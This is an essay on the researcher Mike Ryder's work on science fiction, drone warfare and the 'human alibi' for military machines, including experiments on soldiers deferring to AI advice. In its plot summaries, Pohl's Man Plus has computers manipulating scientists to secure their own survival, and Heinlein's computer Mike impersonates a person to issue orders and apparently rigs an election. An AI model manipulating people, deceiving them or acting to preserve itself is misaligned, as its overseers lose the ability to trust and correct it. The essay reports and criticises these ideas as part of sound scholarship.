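# Mike Ryder: Lancaster University researcher on robot soldiers, war and science fiction

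## Education, university posts and the move from literature to marketing

Mike Ryder is a Lecturer in Marketing at Lancaster University who also writes about drones, robot soldiers and the ethics of war. His doctorate is in English literature, and he came to these subjects through novels, especially American science fiction from the Vietnam War years. In 2026 he published *Science Fiction and the Future of War*. According to Lancaster University's *From Starship Troopers to Warhammer 40k*, the book covers works ranging from classics of military science fiction to little-studied novels such as Bernard Wolfe's *Limbo*. Journalists have also consulted him about real weapons, and the press list in Lancaster University's *Dr Mike Ryder* includes newspaper articles from 2023 on the ethics of military drones and on American drones that can recognise faces.

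A drone is an uncrewed aircraft or vehicle, usually controlled by a distant operator, with computers handling many of the tasks. An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. A common proposal for controlling such weapons is to have a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve a machine's action, such as a strike, before it happens. Ryder doubts that this works as its supporters hope. His central claim is that the human who stays in charge of a weapon often serves mainly to take the blame. Lancaster lists no degree or post of his in engineering, law or the armed forces, so the claim rests on his arguments and reading rather than on inside knowledge.

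### From copywriting to a doctorate

Ryder received a first-class BA in English with Creative Writing from Brunel University, in west London, in 2010; Lancaster University's research portal gives the place and date. His Lancaster staff profile, *Dr Mike Ryder*, lists two undated jobs from before his academic career, as a content writer in the video games industry and as a ghostwriter in healthcare. His author biography from about 2019 at The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, lists him as a content writer from 2010 to 2011 and as senior writer and journalist at EK Communications from 2011 to 2014. Neither entry names an industry, but judging by the order, the first is probably the games job and the second the healthcare one.

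Brunel awarded him an MA in English, with distinction, in August 2014. That year he moved into university communications as a web editor at Canterbury Christ Church University, and in 2016 he took a job in student communications at Lancaster.

Also in 2016, he began his doctorate at Lancaster. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, paid for it through its North West doctoral partnership. His thesis, *Citizen robots* (Ryder, 2020), deals with "biopolitics, the computer, and the Vietnam period". Biopolitics is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for power that works by managing the lives and bodies of a population. The thesis's keywords also include robotization, a term that matters for everything Ryder wrote afterwards. He uses it for the process by which training and monitoring bring people, especially soldiers, to act like programmed machines. He also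 uses "robot" broadly, for any device that does a task without direct human intervention.

Lancaster, where Ryder had been teaching as an associate lecturer since 2018, awarded him his doctorate on 31 January 2020. In his biography at The Conversation, he still described himself as a student of literature and philosophy, with interests in sovereignty, war and military ethics. He listed his novel, *The Darkest Hour* (2018), and a forthcoming chapter on the film *Blade Runner 2049*, but did not mention marketing.

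Lancaster does not date Ryder's appointment as Lecturer in Marketing, but it came after that biography of about 2019. He did consultancy from July to October 2020 for the University of Central Lancashire, one of three universities where he says he has worked in digital communications and marketing. By 2023 he was co-leading a marketing module. He had therefore practised some marketing before he taught it, and his decade of writing copy and running web pages is a more usual qualification for a lectureship in digital marketing than his thesis on Vietnam-era science fiction.

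### Frederik Pohl and the robot prosumer

Ryder (2022) combines literature and marketing in *Lessons from science fiction*, an article on three works by Frederik Pohl (1919–2013), an American science fiction writer and editor who had also worked as an advertising copywriter. The *Journal of Consumer Culture* published the article online in July 2020 and in print in February 2022. Lancaster's repository has held the accepted text since November 2019, so Ryder wrote it for a consumer-research journal while he was still formally a doctoral student in English.

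A prosumer is a consumer who helps produce what they consume. Most writers credit the word to the futurist Alvin Toffler, who in *The Third Wave* (1980) welcomed the prosumer as someone who would reunite production and consumption. Ryder thinks that Toffler failed to ask what could go wrong, and that Pohl had asked this almost thirty years earlier.

Ryder sets up the argument with the Czech writer Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* brought the word "robot" into English in the 1920s. Čapek's robots are factory-made workers, organic rather than metal, and closer to human beings without a will. If workers like these must also buy the goods they make, as Ryder supposes, then machine-like production leads to machine-like consumption.

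*The Space Merchants* (1952), which Pohl wrote with C. M. Kornbluth, is the clearest example. Advertising firms run the world, and Mitchell Courtenay, a star copywriter, must sell one-way trips to Venus, where nobody can live comfortably. Then someone steals his identity, and he ends up working in a plant that harvests Chlorella, an alga. Each shift leaves him dehydrated, as his employers intend. A squirt of a drink called Popsie costs him twenty-five cents of his pay, one squirt is not quite enough, and by payday he is eight dollars deeper in debt. He escapes only by writing propaganda for a group of revolutionaries. Ryder argues that Courtenay can do this because he used to create advertisements, while the workers around him have never seen the cycle from outside and do not know they are in it.

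In "The Midas Plague" (1954), energy is cheap, factories make too much, and consuming is a civic duty with quotas. Morey Fry cannot keep up. After a psychologist fails to cure him, he reprograms his household robots to consume on his behalf, and comes home to find the butler in his golfing shoes, wearing out golf balls. Fry then fits the robots with "satisfaction circuits" so that they enjoy using things up. This makes them work harder and produce more goods, which they also want to consume, and scientists declare Fry a genius.

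Ryder sees the robots as representing the people. He borrows from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who argued that people come to desire the arrangements that oppress them, because many small pressures have shaped what they want. They called this microfascism. Their example is the office manager, whose power is spread so thinly through an organisation that nobody can trace it to a single point. Ryder concludes that this makes it hard to assign responsibility for any single act. He is writing about shopping here, but the same difficulty is also why he is suspicious of the human in the loop.

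The last story, "The Man Who Ate the World" (1956), is about the damage done to Sonny Trumie, whose parents took away his teddy bear when he was a child and told him he had to do his part. As an adult he lives on an island with robots for company and compulsively consumes so much that he strains the local infrastructure. The authorities finally get through to him when one of their team dresses as a giant teddy bear. Ryder reasonably suspects that Pohl was making fun of this cure as well as the compulsive consumption.

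Ryder applies these ideas to real consumers through standardisation. A platform can offer an enormous range of choice only if all its buyers and sellers behave in ways the template allows for. Ryder calls the choice on offer "prescription packaged as choice". Uber's passengers and drivers rate each other, so the firm standardises the passengers too. In 2019 Uber gave users of its premium service a button to ask the driver not to talk. In Pokémon GO, a phone game that people play by walking around real places, the players serve as one another's opponents. They turn up at a given place and time to fill, unpaid, a role for which a games company would once have programmed computer-controlled characters.

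This is persuasive about how such companies treat their users, but much less so about what happens to those users. Ryder has no interviews with players or drivers and no data on how they behave. He asserts that the players' experience "isn't really an experience at all", which many of them would dispute. People who join a Sunday football team also turn up at a fixed place and time, follow rules they did not write and serve as one another's opponents, but nobody thinks this turns them into machines. The argument would benefit from a way to distinguish scripts that people follow for their own ends from scripts used to exploit them. One possible test is whether people can leave. Courtenay cannot leave the Chlorella plant without paying a debt that his work keeps increasing, whereas a bored Pokémon player can delete the app. Uber drivers may be closer to Courtenay, though Ryder grants that the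 firm gives them work they might otherwise lack.

Lancaster's press office titled its release *Sci-fi foretold social media, Uber and Augmented Reality*. Ryder is more careful in the article, where he concedes that his examples "don't predict social media specifically". In his quoted remarks, he says science fiction is useful for testing "what-if" scenarios, so that policymakers think about a technology before it becomes too powerful to control. That claim is more modest and better, because a story can show how a bad arrangement would work without being evidence that the arrangement is coming.

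In a shorter version for the magazine of Lancaster University Management School, Ryder added that people put too much faith in digital assistants, which are really algorithms. Companies encourage this by hiring professional scriptwriters to give the assistants a personality. He thinks the opposite mistake is possible too. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), people keep adding resources to a computer until it becomes conscious, with access to every system on the Moon.

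### The marketing post

Ryder's current duties are mostly educational. Lancaster University lists him as Teaching Director of the marketing department and Programme Director of the MSc in Digital and Social Media Marketing, and he teaches digital marketing, social media and advertising to undergraduates and postgraduates. He appears to have become Teaching Director recently, since the post is on his profile as of August 2026 but was absent in March, when the university was still calling the MSc new. An earlier biography, published with Ryder and Galindo's *Lessons from teaching mixed-sized cohorts*, lists him as leader of the digital marketing pathway in a different degree, the MSc in Advanced Marketing Management.

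Ryder is a Senior Fellow of Advance HE, the British body that accredits university teachers. In 2023 he shared a Pilkington Award, Lancaster's teaching prize, with the rest of the team behind the Social Media Marketing module, according to Lancaster University's *Pilkington Award for Teaching*. He and Anna Galindo led the module together, and Anton Siebert taught it at Lancaster's campus in Leipzig.

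Two of his memberships relate to weapons. He belongs to the behavioural science side of Security Lancaster, the university's security research centre, and to the society and human behaviour group of the Lancaster Intelligent, Robotic and Autonomous Systems Centre. These memberships are limited evidence of weapons research, since the one research project under his name at Lancaster University, which ran from December 2023 to November 2024, was about student attendance.

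His recent work on AI concerns consumers and artists. The proceedings of the Academy of Marketing (2026) conference, held in Manchester in July, include a short paper by Mohammad Amayreh, Eman Gadalla, Ryder and Ahmad Daryanto on consumer vulnerability and generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Marketing scholars have tended to study vulnerability in extreme cases or particular groups, but this paper treats it as a situation anyone can fall into. A chatbot invents facts, carries biases from its training and does not show how it reached an answer, and each of these leaves the user with less control or less information than the system's maker has. The paper is a research agenda with no data yet, and Ryder is the third of four authors, so it is poor evidence of his personal views. Like the Pohl article, it is about ordinary consumers losing control without noticing, but it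 does not call them robots.

Another 2026 talk, on how artists in creative leisure communities are coming to terms with AI, also appears on the profile of Mengjun Tao. Tao is a doctoral researcher in the Management School who previously worked on image-generation algorithms. Ryder supervises two postgraduate researchers, according to Lancaster University.

Ryder also researches subjects other than war. He helped to organise a two-day conference in September 2025 on Warhammer, the British tabletop war game, and wrote a chapter that year on its maker, Games Workshop, and the perils of online communities. He and the linguist Alexandra Krendel published an article in *Medical Humanities* on how science fiction shapes ideas about human reproduction, and a blog post on artificial wombs. His other 2025 publications at Lancaster University are a blog post on whether interdisciplinarity is a myth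 and a paper on sustainable development in business education, which he wrote with fifteen co-authors.

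## The doctoral thesis on computers, citizens and the Vietnam War

Ryder submitted *Citizen Robots* in October 2019, supervised by Brian Baker and Arthur Bradley. It is a work of literary criticism built around the historical claim that the computer changed how the American state saw its citizens between 1955 and 1975. In his account, citizens became "packets of information" for a machine to sort and manage, and they mostly went along with this because they wanted the services they got in return. Ryder adapts Foucault's description of Vietnam as "the gates of our world" to argue that the war was the way into government by computer.

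### The evidence from the war

The period starts in 1955 because the United States set up its military advisory group for Vietnam that year. Also that year, the computer scientist John McCarthy made the first recorded use of the term "artificial intelligence", in a grant proposal, and Ray Kroc opened his first McDonald's franchise. The franchise is relevant because Ryder calls Vietnam the first McDonaldized war, drawing on "McDonaldization", the sociologist George Ritzer's term for the spread of efficiency, calculation, predictability and control through society.

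Ryder's main example is Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968. During the Second World War McNamara worked in the Office of Statistical Control, which applied the methods of Harvard Business School to bombing. He later became an executive at Ford. People trained in these methods believed that anyone who understood planning and control could run any organisation. McNamara's biographer Paul Hendrickson remarks that the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh had never been to Harvard Business School. In Vietnam the American army measured its progress by counting enemy dead.

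Two projects show the same faith in data. In Igloo White (1968–1973), American forces laid sensors along the Ho Chi Minh trail, the enemy's supply route, to track movements automatically. Ryder says it cost around $6 billion and had little or no effect. The Hamlet Evaluation Survey, which he dates to 1969–1974, used computers to map how far the army had pacified Vietnamese villages, but there were doubts about how people collected and reported the figures. He also lists the first mass deployment of Lightning Bug surveillance drones, in 1965. He thinks commanders still have an appetite for data. A Pentagon test office found that video from the Predator, a much later drone, gave its viewers 20/200 vision, which counts as legal blindness for American drivers.

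All this is good evidence that commanders wanted information about the war from machines and trusted it too much. It is weaker evidence about citizens, since the people whom the sensors tracked and the survey graded were Vietnamese. For the United States itself, Ryder points to the first recognisable credit card (1958), public health insurance for the old and the poor (1965) and Vance Packard's 1957 exposé of psychological advertising. These developments produced more records about Americans, but they do not show whether officials came to think differently of the people in the records. A study of one agency's files would have tested that better than a list of such developments.

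### What techno-biopolitics adds to Foucault

Foucault dated biopolitics to the second half of the eighteenth century, when rulers began to concern themselves with the population as a whole. He called this power "massifying". The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben thinks it is much older, as old as a ruler's power to put someone outside the law, where others can kill him without committing murder. Another Italian, Roberto Esposito, argues that biopolitics works on the single body and the whole population together. Ryder builds on Esposito, whose view fits computers well. A searchable database can describe a population, as a table of deaths does, and also pick out one person from millions.

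Writers on biopolitics have long asked how the powerful draw the line between humans and animals, because it is easier to kill people once you have classed them as animals. Ryder's own addition is to include robots in this scheme, and he calls the result techno-biopolitics. The benefit is clearest with soldiers, whom an army can train to obey like machines and then, when something goes wrong, put on trial as free human beings. This is the most useful idea in the thesis, and it leads directly to what he calls the human alibi, the person who takes the blame for a machine-like process.

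The theory around it is looser. Ryder calls for a theory of techno-biopolitics more than he develops one. He says that he uses his philosophers "tactically, rather than strategically", taking from each whatever helps with a given novel. Agamben and Foucault disagree about when biopolitics began, and this ought to matter to Ryder because he says that it was reborn in 1955.

### The state, language and surveillance

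The first chapter treats the state as a computer. In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, a conscious computer named Mike helps the Moon's colonists overthrow their rulers. He speaks as a woman to put one rebel at ease. He also invents a leader named Adam Selene, whom nobody can meet, although one informer believes he has met him. When Earth attacks, Mike imitates the voice of the narrator, Mannie, to give an order without asking him, and Mannie is proud of him. Mannie also suspects that Mike has rigged the election. Ryder concludes that the rebels have replaced a visible ruler with one they cannot see.

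He pairs this with Ursula Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974), set partly on Anarres, an anarchist world where a computer called Divlab assigns work. Tirin writes a play that his neighbours think immoral. They bully him into asking for therapy, and Divlab posts him far away. This destroys him, though no one person decided on it. The Pohl article describes the same microfascism, but the idea works better here because Le Guin shows how it harms someone. The chapter opens with Bernard Wolfe's *Limbo*, whose hero decides that everyone he knew was a little war computer.

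Chapter 2 moves from computers to orders. Le Guin's *The Word for World Is Forest* is about Earth colonists who are stripping a planet of its trees, and Ryder reads it as a direct comment on Vietnam. One colonist, Captain Davidson, rapes and murders native Athsheans. Visiting officials then bring a device that sends messages instantly across space, and tell the colonists that they no longer have an excuse for "irresponsible autonomy". Ryder finds it odd that the officials blame the colonists for acting freely but respond by tightening control from Earth, as if the lack of control had been the fault all along.

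He finds the same confusion in military law. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former lieutenant colonel, argues that soldiers have always been autonomous weapon systems, because they must use their own judgement to carry out orders. A 2012 report for the US Department of Defense said that no soldier is fully autonomous. Ryder thinks the two agree in substance, because soldiers do judge for themselves, but within limits set by training and law. The extreme case is Samuel Delany's *Babel-17* (1966), in which an enemy programs a man called the Butcher through a language that has no word for "I". The Butcher says that his hand has killed people, and he cannot criticise himself because he has no self.

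From here Ryder reasons that a soldier is either a free agent who should answer for his acts or a cog who should not. He admits that real cases are less clear-cut but keeps returning to this false choice. Courts can treat orders and training as reasons to blame a soldier less without letting him off. Ryder's main real example, the 1968 massacre at My Lai, also counts against him. Some of the soldiers there refused to shoot, and the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and the villagers. These men had been through the army's training too. Ryder wrongly writes that only Lieutenant William Calley stood trial. Courts-martial also tried and acquitted Calley's captain, Ernest Medina, and several others. Calley was the only man convicted, however, so it is still reasonable to suspect that he took the blame for his superiors.

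The third chapter is about surveillance. In Philip K. Dick's *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said* (1974), a television star named Jason Taverner finds that every record of him has vanished. The police mistakenly pull the file of a diesel mechanic called Taverns, and the error passes from office to office because each one trusts the last. Later they fix a tracker and a tiny bomb to Taverner. The surveillance in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* (1966) doesn't rely on equipment. Charlie Gordon, who has an IQ of 68, thinks the men at his bakery are his friends, though they are laughing at him. After an experiment makes him a genius, they resent him.

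The historical example in this chapter is SAGE, an American network of the 1950s for detecting Soviet bombers. Its computers stood mostly above ground, where they would have been among the first targets, and long-range missiles made it obsolete from 1957. Ryder follows the historian Paul Edwards in arguing that SAGE worked better as ideology than as defence. This supports his larger case by explaining how a system like Igloo White could matter even though it failed, since people may change their behaviour because they think a machine can see them.

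### How the powered suit makes a soldier into an instrument

Chapter 4 is the part of the thesis closest to Ryder's later work on weapons. Two of the three novels it discusses are about infantry in powered suits, which make the wearer stronger and faster. In Heinlein's *Starship Troopers* (1959), Johnny Rico volunteers to fight aliens called the Bugs. In Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War* (1974), the army conscripts William Mandella to fight the Taurans. Because he travels near the speed of light, centuries pass on Earth while he is away.

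Ryder begins with the cost of a soldier. Before the raid that opens *Starship Troopers*, a sergeant tells his men that each of them has cost the government more than half a million, counting weapons, armour and training, and that the man himself is worth thirty cents, which makes him the cheapest part of an expensive weapon.

The suit then closes the gap between the soldier and his equipment. Rico is inside his weapon, so he cannot put it down as an ordinary infantryman can put down his rifle. He likes not having to think about the suit. This, he says, leaves him free to follow his trade, "slaughter". Ryder emphasises that word because Rico's instructor had taught him that war is controlled violence for a purpose, and the reader never sees when controlled violence became slaughter. This reading is part of Ryder's defence of Heinlein against critics who call the novel fascist and who, he thinks,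 have missed the irony.

Ryder explains what the soldier has become by drawing on Agamben's *The Use of Bodies*, which returns to Aristotle's account of slavery. A weaver's tool makes something new, while people only use a bed or a coat. Agamben groups the slave with the bed and the coat, as a living instrument whose life is not properly human but who makes a fully human life possible for others. Ryder puts the soldier in the slave's place, so the civilian can say, "I am human because I am not (yet) a soldier". The "yet" is there because the state can call on anyone. When Mandella and his partner Marygay re-enlist, they learn that they never left the army and were only on inactive status.

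The comparison fits Haldeman's conscripts better than Heinlein's volunteers. Aristotle's slave has no part in politics, whereas people in *Starship Troopers* earn the vote by serving. They do not get it until they leave the forces, though, so Rico is something like Agamben's slave while he serves.

The instrument then starts to control its user, and Mandella feels like both puppet and puppeteer. He steers the suit, but the battle computer can send a pulse that detonates the plutonium in the suit's power plant to keep the enemy from taking him alive. The army has also used hypnosis to plant suggestions that make it easier for him to kill. Mandella knows that "I was just following orders" stopped being an acceptable excuse in the twentieth century. A soldier can refuse an order he hears, but Mandella wonders what a man can do when the orders come from his own unconscious. For Ryder, responsibility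 breaks down at this point.

Ryder treats the two novels as more alike than they are. He writes that battle computers can kill the soldiers in both, but the passage he quotes is Haldeman's. Heinlein's officers can put Rico to sleep by hypnosis, but Rico's suit copies his own movements. Heinlein also insists that the infantryman is a free man, driven from within. Ryder answers that this feeling of freedom only shows how well the indoctrination has worked. If both obedience and feeling free are evidence of control, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

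The suit also affects people who never wear one. Agamben calls a mark a signature when it also guides how people behave towards whatever bears it. A uniform is such a mark, and Ryder adds that it makes people think of past wars and future enemies. It reminds civilians that they are under threat and that the state might one day want them as well.

### Why Ryder thinks it ends in full mechanisation

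In Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976), scientists rebuild a man's body to do the job of a suit, so that he can live on Mars. Their first subject, Will Hartnett, dies because his new senses send his brain more than it can handle, and the man who performs the autopsy finds it rather like stripping down a carbine. Roger Torraway takes Hartnett's place. The scientists give him a computer to filter what he sees, and remove his penis without warning him, since the new body has no need of one. The ending reveals that computers have been telling the story and that they arranged the whole programme to secure their own survival, using the scientists as well as Torraway.

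Ryder bases his prediction on the way Hartnett's death leads to Torraway's filter. Engineers improve a person with a machine, but the machine produces more than a person can cope with. They conclude that the human part is the weak part and add another machine to help it, and the cycle repeats. They ask how to alter the person and what else they could add, but never whether they should. Nobody decides to remove the human being, and there is no single moment when Torraway stops being a man.

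The mechanism is believable, because cameras that record more than people can watch do create a demand for software to monitor the footage. But engineers who have overloaded someone can also give him less to look at, or more time. Pohl's scientists cannot do either, because they need a man who can survive on Mars and because the computers are manipulating them. Ryder concedes that Torraway, an astronaut, is not a soldier in the way that Rico and Mandella are. Yet the last and most important step in his argument about the future of soldiers depends on Torraway's story.

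The final chapter covers Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985), in which a boy destroys an alien species in what he thinks is a simulation.

### What the novels can establish

Ryder defines science fiction as imaginative fiction that "considers the condition of the human through alternate or speculative frameworks". He prefers this to the definitions of the critics Darko Suvin and Roger Luckhurst, who in his view treat the genre as a reaction to the world as it is. He wants fiction that explores what the world might become and what separates people from animals and machines. He also justifies his method on this basis, saying that the novels put into fictional form both the philosophers' ideas and the tendencies that historians have found in the period.

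Ryder says he chose the books for their "illustrative value" and does not claim to be comprehensive. All of them won awards, in many cases the Hugo, which fans vote for, or the Nebula, which writers vote for. These awards show that the books mattered to people who cared about science fiction, but not how widely other Americans shared the same fears. Ryder also picked the books partly because they deal with control and computers, so we can't infer from them how common that theme was.

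Some evidence suggests that the genre reached beyond its fans. When *Popular Electronics* put the Altair 8800, an early home computer, on its cover in January 1975, it announced that a favourite topic of science fiction writers had arrived. The writers also took sides over Vietnam. In June 1968 the magazine *Galaxy* printed two paid advertisements side by side, one signed by authors and editors who supported the war and the other by those who opposed it, including Le Guin.

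The novels are decent evidence of what a group of thoughtful Americans worried about. They also help in working out ideas, as Haldeman's hypnotised conscript makes the problem of following orders clearer than most real cases could. But finding out what happened to the men who fought in Vietnam requires their letters, their court records and interviews with them. The fiction may even mislead readers about computers. Mike, the battle computer and the machines behind *Man Plus* are all frighteningly capable, whereas the computers that Ryder describes in Vietnam were expensive and often useless, and the harm came from commanders who trusted their output.

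## Three articles on war computers, drones and soldiers bred for war

Ryder developed his thesis material on *Limbo* and *Ender's Game* into two articles and wrote a third on the Warhammer universe. All three appeared in peer-reviewed journals between 2020 and 2023. The human alibi is central to the two articles from the thesis, while the Warhammer article is more about orders and emergencies.

### Blaming the computer in *Limbo*

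Ryder (2020) discusses Bernard Wolfe's 1952 satire in *EMSIAC Wars*. In it, two computers run the Third World War from opposite sides and send their troops orders by ticker tape. Both are named EMSIAC, after the real American military computer ENIAC. Dr Martine, a neurosurgeon who treats the wounded, deserts in October 1972. He smashes the EMSIAC printer in his plane and escapes to an island, where he stays for eighteen years. When he returns, men are having their arms and legs cut off to make war impossible. They got the idea from his war diary, which was full of bitter jokes that his colleague Helder took literally. Many of these men fit artificial limbs that make them more dangerous than they were before. The next war breaks out at a sports tournament, where one team has weapons built into its limbs.

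People built the computer EMSIAC and soldiers chose to follow its orders, yet everyone blames it for the last war. Ryder explains the blame through the French theorist René Girard, who argued that a community protects itself by turning its violence on a victim it can do without. This only works if the victim resembles the community, so people must first treat the computer as capable of guilt. Wolfe's computers fail in oddly human ways. When one goes down, the other stops too, because its designers built it for a game with two players. Ryder objects that the surviving side should have won, though he suspects that Wolfe included the flaw on purpose.

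Ryder then says that drone warfare reverses this. In *Limbo* humans shift the blame onto machines, whereas drone operators "serve as human alibis for the machines". But a drone wouldn't be put on trial, so it doesn't need an alibi. The people who might need one are those who bought the software, set its limits and ordered the mission. So blame moves away from these people, as it does from the humans in *Limbo*, but onto someone junior instead of a machine.

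### The crews in *Ender's Game*

In Orson Scott Card's novel, the military takes the boy, Ender Wiggin, from his parents and trains him to fight aliens. He wins what he thinks is a simulation, and only then learns that the ships he sacrificed had people on them. In *The Literature of Drones*, Ryder (2023) asks why the fleet carried crews if children could control the ships remotely.

Ryder considers several possible reasons for sending the crews. They might be a backup in case the machines fail, but he thinks people fail more often. Sending them might be a custom, or commanders might feel that a war without human sacrifice is not a real war. The crews might also be ethical cover, but Ryder finds them insufficient for that because people at home do not remember their sacrifice and the aliens do not recognise it. The crews also never countermand an order.

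Ender is a better example of an alibi. An officer tells him that his superiors aimed him like a gun and are responsible, yet Ender is the one who cannot go home. Ryder calls this "deferred responsibility". Card complicates it, because a court martial in the novel tries and acquits Colonel Graff, who ran Ender's school, although the trial also damages Ender's reputation.

The critic John Kessel has accused Card of writing a "guiltless genocide", in which only a person's intentions count. Ryder finds this too simple, because the school deceived Ender and shaped everything he did, leaving him little choice. That is a fair defence of Ender, but it does little to answer Kessel's objection that Card arranged the story to keep the boy innocent.

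### Space Marines and the permanent emergency

In *Conscripts From Birth* (*Fantastika Journal*, 2021), Ryder discusses Warhammer 40,000, the futuristic version of the game Warhammer, which has hundreds of tie-in books. Its human empire, the Imperium, is always at war, and the empire's best troops are the Space Marines. Recruiters choose them young, usually after they have proved themselves in a fight. Surgeons rebuild their bodies, and hypnosis and conditioning make them forget most of their former lives.

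Ryder reads them through Giorgio Agamben's idea that modern states use a permanent emergency to suspend the law until the suspension becomes normal. The Imperium's Inquisitors can wipe out a planet if they think the threat is great enough, and its forces kill heretics for what they might do. Ryder compares this with American and allied drone strikes on terror suspects. In a Western country the police would arrest such suspects and a court would try them, but governments have justified strikes abroad by saying that the local state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with them.

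This is a serious criticism, but Ryder overstates it when he says that the suspects die "based solely on the possibility" of becoming a threat. He himself reports that the American government claims the right to kill people who pose an imminent threat. Officials may interpret "imminent" very loosely, but critics can still hold them to that standard, whereas there is no such standard for an Inquisitor.

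The article is more useful on how an army can take decisions away from its soldiers. Argel Tal, a marine whose legion rebels, thinks that following orders is a weak excuse. Ryder can find no single moment when Argel Tal chose treason, only a long series of orders and loyalty to his comrades. Another marine says that marines are weapons and so don't need to know the reason for a mission. Drone operators can be in a similar position, because they cannot judge whether a name belongs on a target list if they don't know why it is there.

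Ryder sees a paradox in punishing soldiers for disobeying orders and also for obeying unlawful ones. The duty to obey covers only lawful orders, so in principle there is no paradox, though a soldier under fire may struggle to tell which orders are lawful. Part of the answer is also in Ryder's own notes. In one, he quotes the Nuremberg principle that superior orders do not excuse a crime "provided a moral choice was in fact possible". In another, he mentions Nathaniel Garro, a marine who refuses to follow his legion into treason, and suggests that this could be a flaw in Garro's training.

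### The human alibi argument

Ryder does not set out the argument formally, but in the articles on *Limbo* and *Ender's Game* it runs roughly as follows:

1. Training and incentives lead drone operators to do what the system indicates.
2. An operator who will not refuse adds no decision of their own.
3. The military keeps the operator anyway.
4. So the operator's main function is to carry the responsibility.

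Ryder bases his account of the incentives on Laurie Calhoun's book *We Kill Because We Can*. Calhoun argues that the business of drone operators is to kill, and that the agencies behind them become dispensable if they don't. Ryder adds that the military can measure success only in hours logged and targets killed, much as it counted bodies in Vietnam. He asks why an operator would ever say no. But Calhoun's point is mainly about agencies protecting their budgets, and a pilot may not care about those. If hours count as success, a crew can also succeed by watching a house all night without firing.

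Ryder also exaggerates how much the machines of the time did. He writes that computers fly the drones, select the targets and guide the missiles. But a Reaper, the main American attack drone when he was writing, has a pilot and a sensor operator, who keeps a laser on the target for the missile to follow. His description is closer to newer software such as the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help American forces find targets. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, twenty people in an American army corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. Ryder's question about saying no is more pressing now that so few people handle so many targets.

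### Whether soldiers defer to machines

Experiments so far give little support to the idea that soldiers defer automatically. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier pictures, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all the trials in which an AI advised them, rightly or wrongly. The figure was 9% for 702 young, university-educated members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the researchers' model.

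The cadets also rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, by the researchers' count. That number is harder to interpret because it is based on cadets keeping their first answers, and Kahn and colleagues concede that the cadets may have been confident in those answers rather than suspicious of the AI.

An Israeli experiment is closer to what Ryder has in mind. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 military personnel with a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared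 when participants got more detail.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets in Australia watch filmed encounters and decide whether to fire a remote gun. On-screen labels styled like AI software named the objects in view, sometimes wrongly, but had no detectable effect on the cadets' decisions. However, the cadets could see for themselves whether a man was holding a rifle or a camera, which an officer approving a name from a database cannot do.

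None of these volunteers had worked for months with a system that was nearly always right, or had a commander waiting for the next target. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review finding that people wrongly defer to a machine more often when it is consistently accurate. They also warn that an army could instruct staff, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. An operator who doubted the algorithm might then defer to it because of the rules.

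Something like this may have happened in Iran. On 28 February 2026, two American missiles hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg report about an unreleased Pentagon review, which found that outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. We can't tell from this strike how often operators defer, because it had several causes and the account is second-hand. But it suggests that experiments on individuals miss part of the problem, since the people who might have caught the mistake may no longer have been there.

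Software can also narrow a commander's choice beforehand. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes workflows in which AI determines which options the commander sees. The commander can refuse the building on the screen but cannot pick an alternative that the AI left out.

### If the operator might say no

Ryder concedes that there is always "the possibility, however remote, that the human might say no". He needs this concession, because nobody could plausibly blame an operator who was unable to refuse. But it weakens his conclusion, because an operator who approved ninety-nine strikes in a row, but would have stopped any of them on seeing a school, still made a decision each time. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor whom Ryder also cites in his thesis, says that commanders can never be completely confident that even trained soldiers will comply.

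The argument therefore holds for operators who lack the time, information or freedom to refuse, and research is needed to find out how many operators this describes. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that flags suspected militants in Gaza, said officers had only seconds to check each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

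If so, the most important decision was made before any operator saw a name. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, whose *Drone Theory* Ryder uses in both articles, calls this the "decision about the decision". Someone chooses one value that settles every later case. Chamayou compares this choice to signing a death sentence that can be repeated forever. Whoever set the value is a better target for Ryder's criticism than the operator, because an inquiry could identify that person.

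### The soldier caught smoking

Chamayou also describes a soldier who has an enemy in his sights and sees that the man is away from the fighting, smoking or naked. Many soldiers do not shoot. Chamayou thinks they ask themselves what they would become if they did, and want to remain combatants rather than become assassins. A robot would fire, and he fears robots because they never disobey.

Ryder replies that the soldier should shoot, since the enemy may later kill one of the soldier's comrades. A robot might make the more ethical choice, because fear and tiredness would not affect it. The robot is also so accurate that letting the smoker run would hardly improve his chances. Ryder adds that soldiers hesitate when their training fails, and concludes that there is "no such thing" as the human decision.

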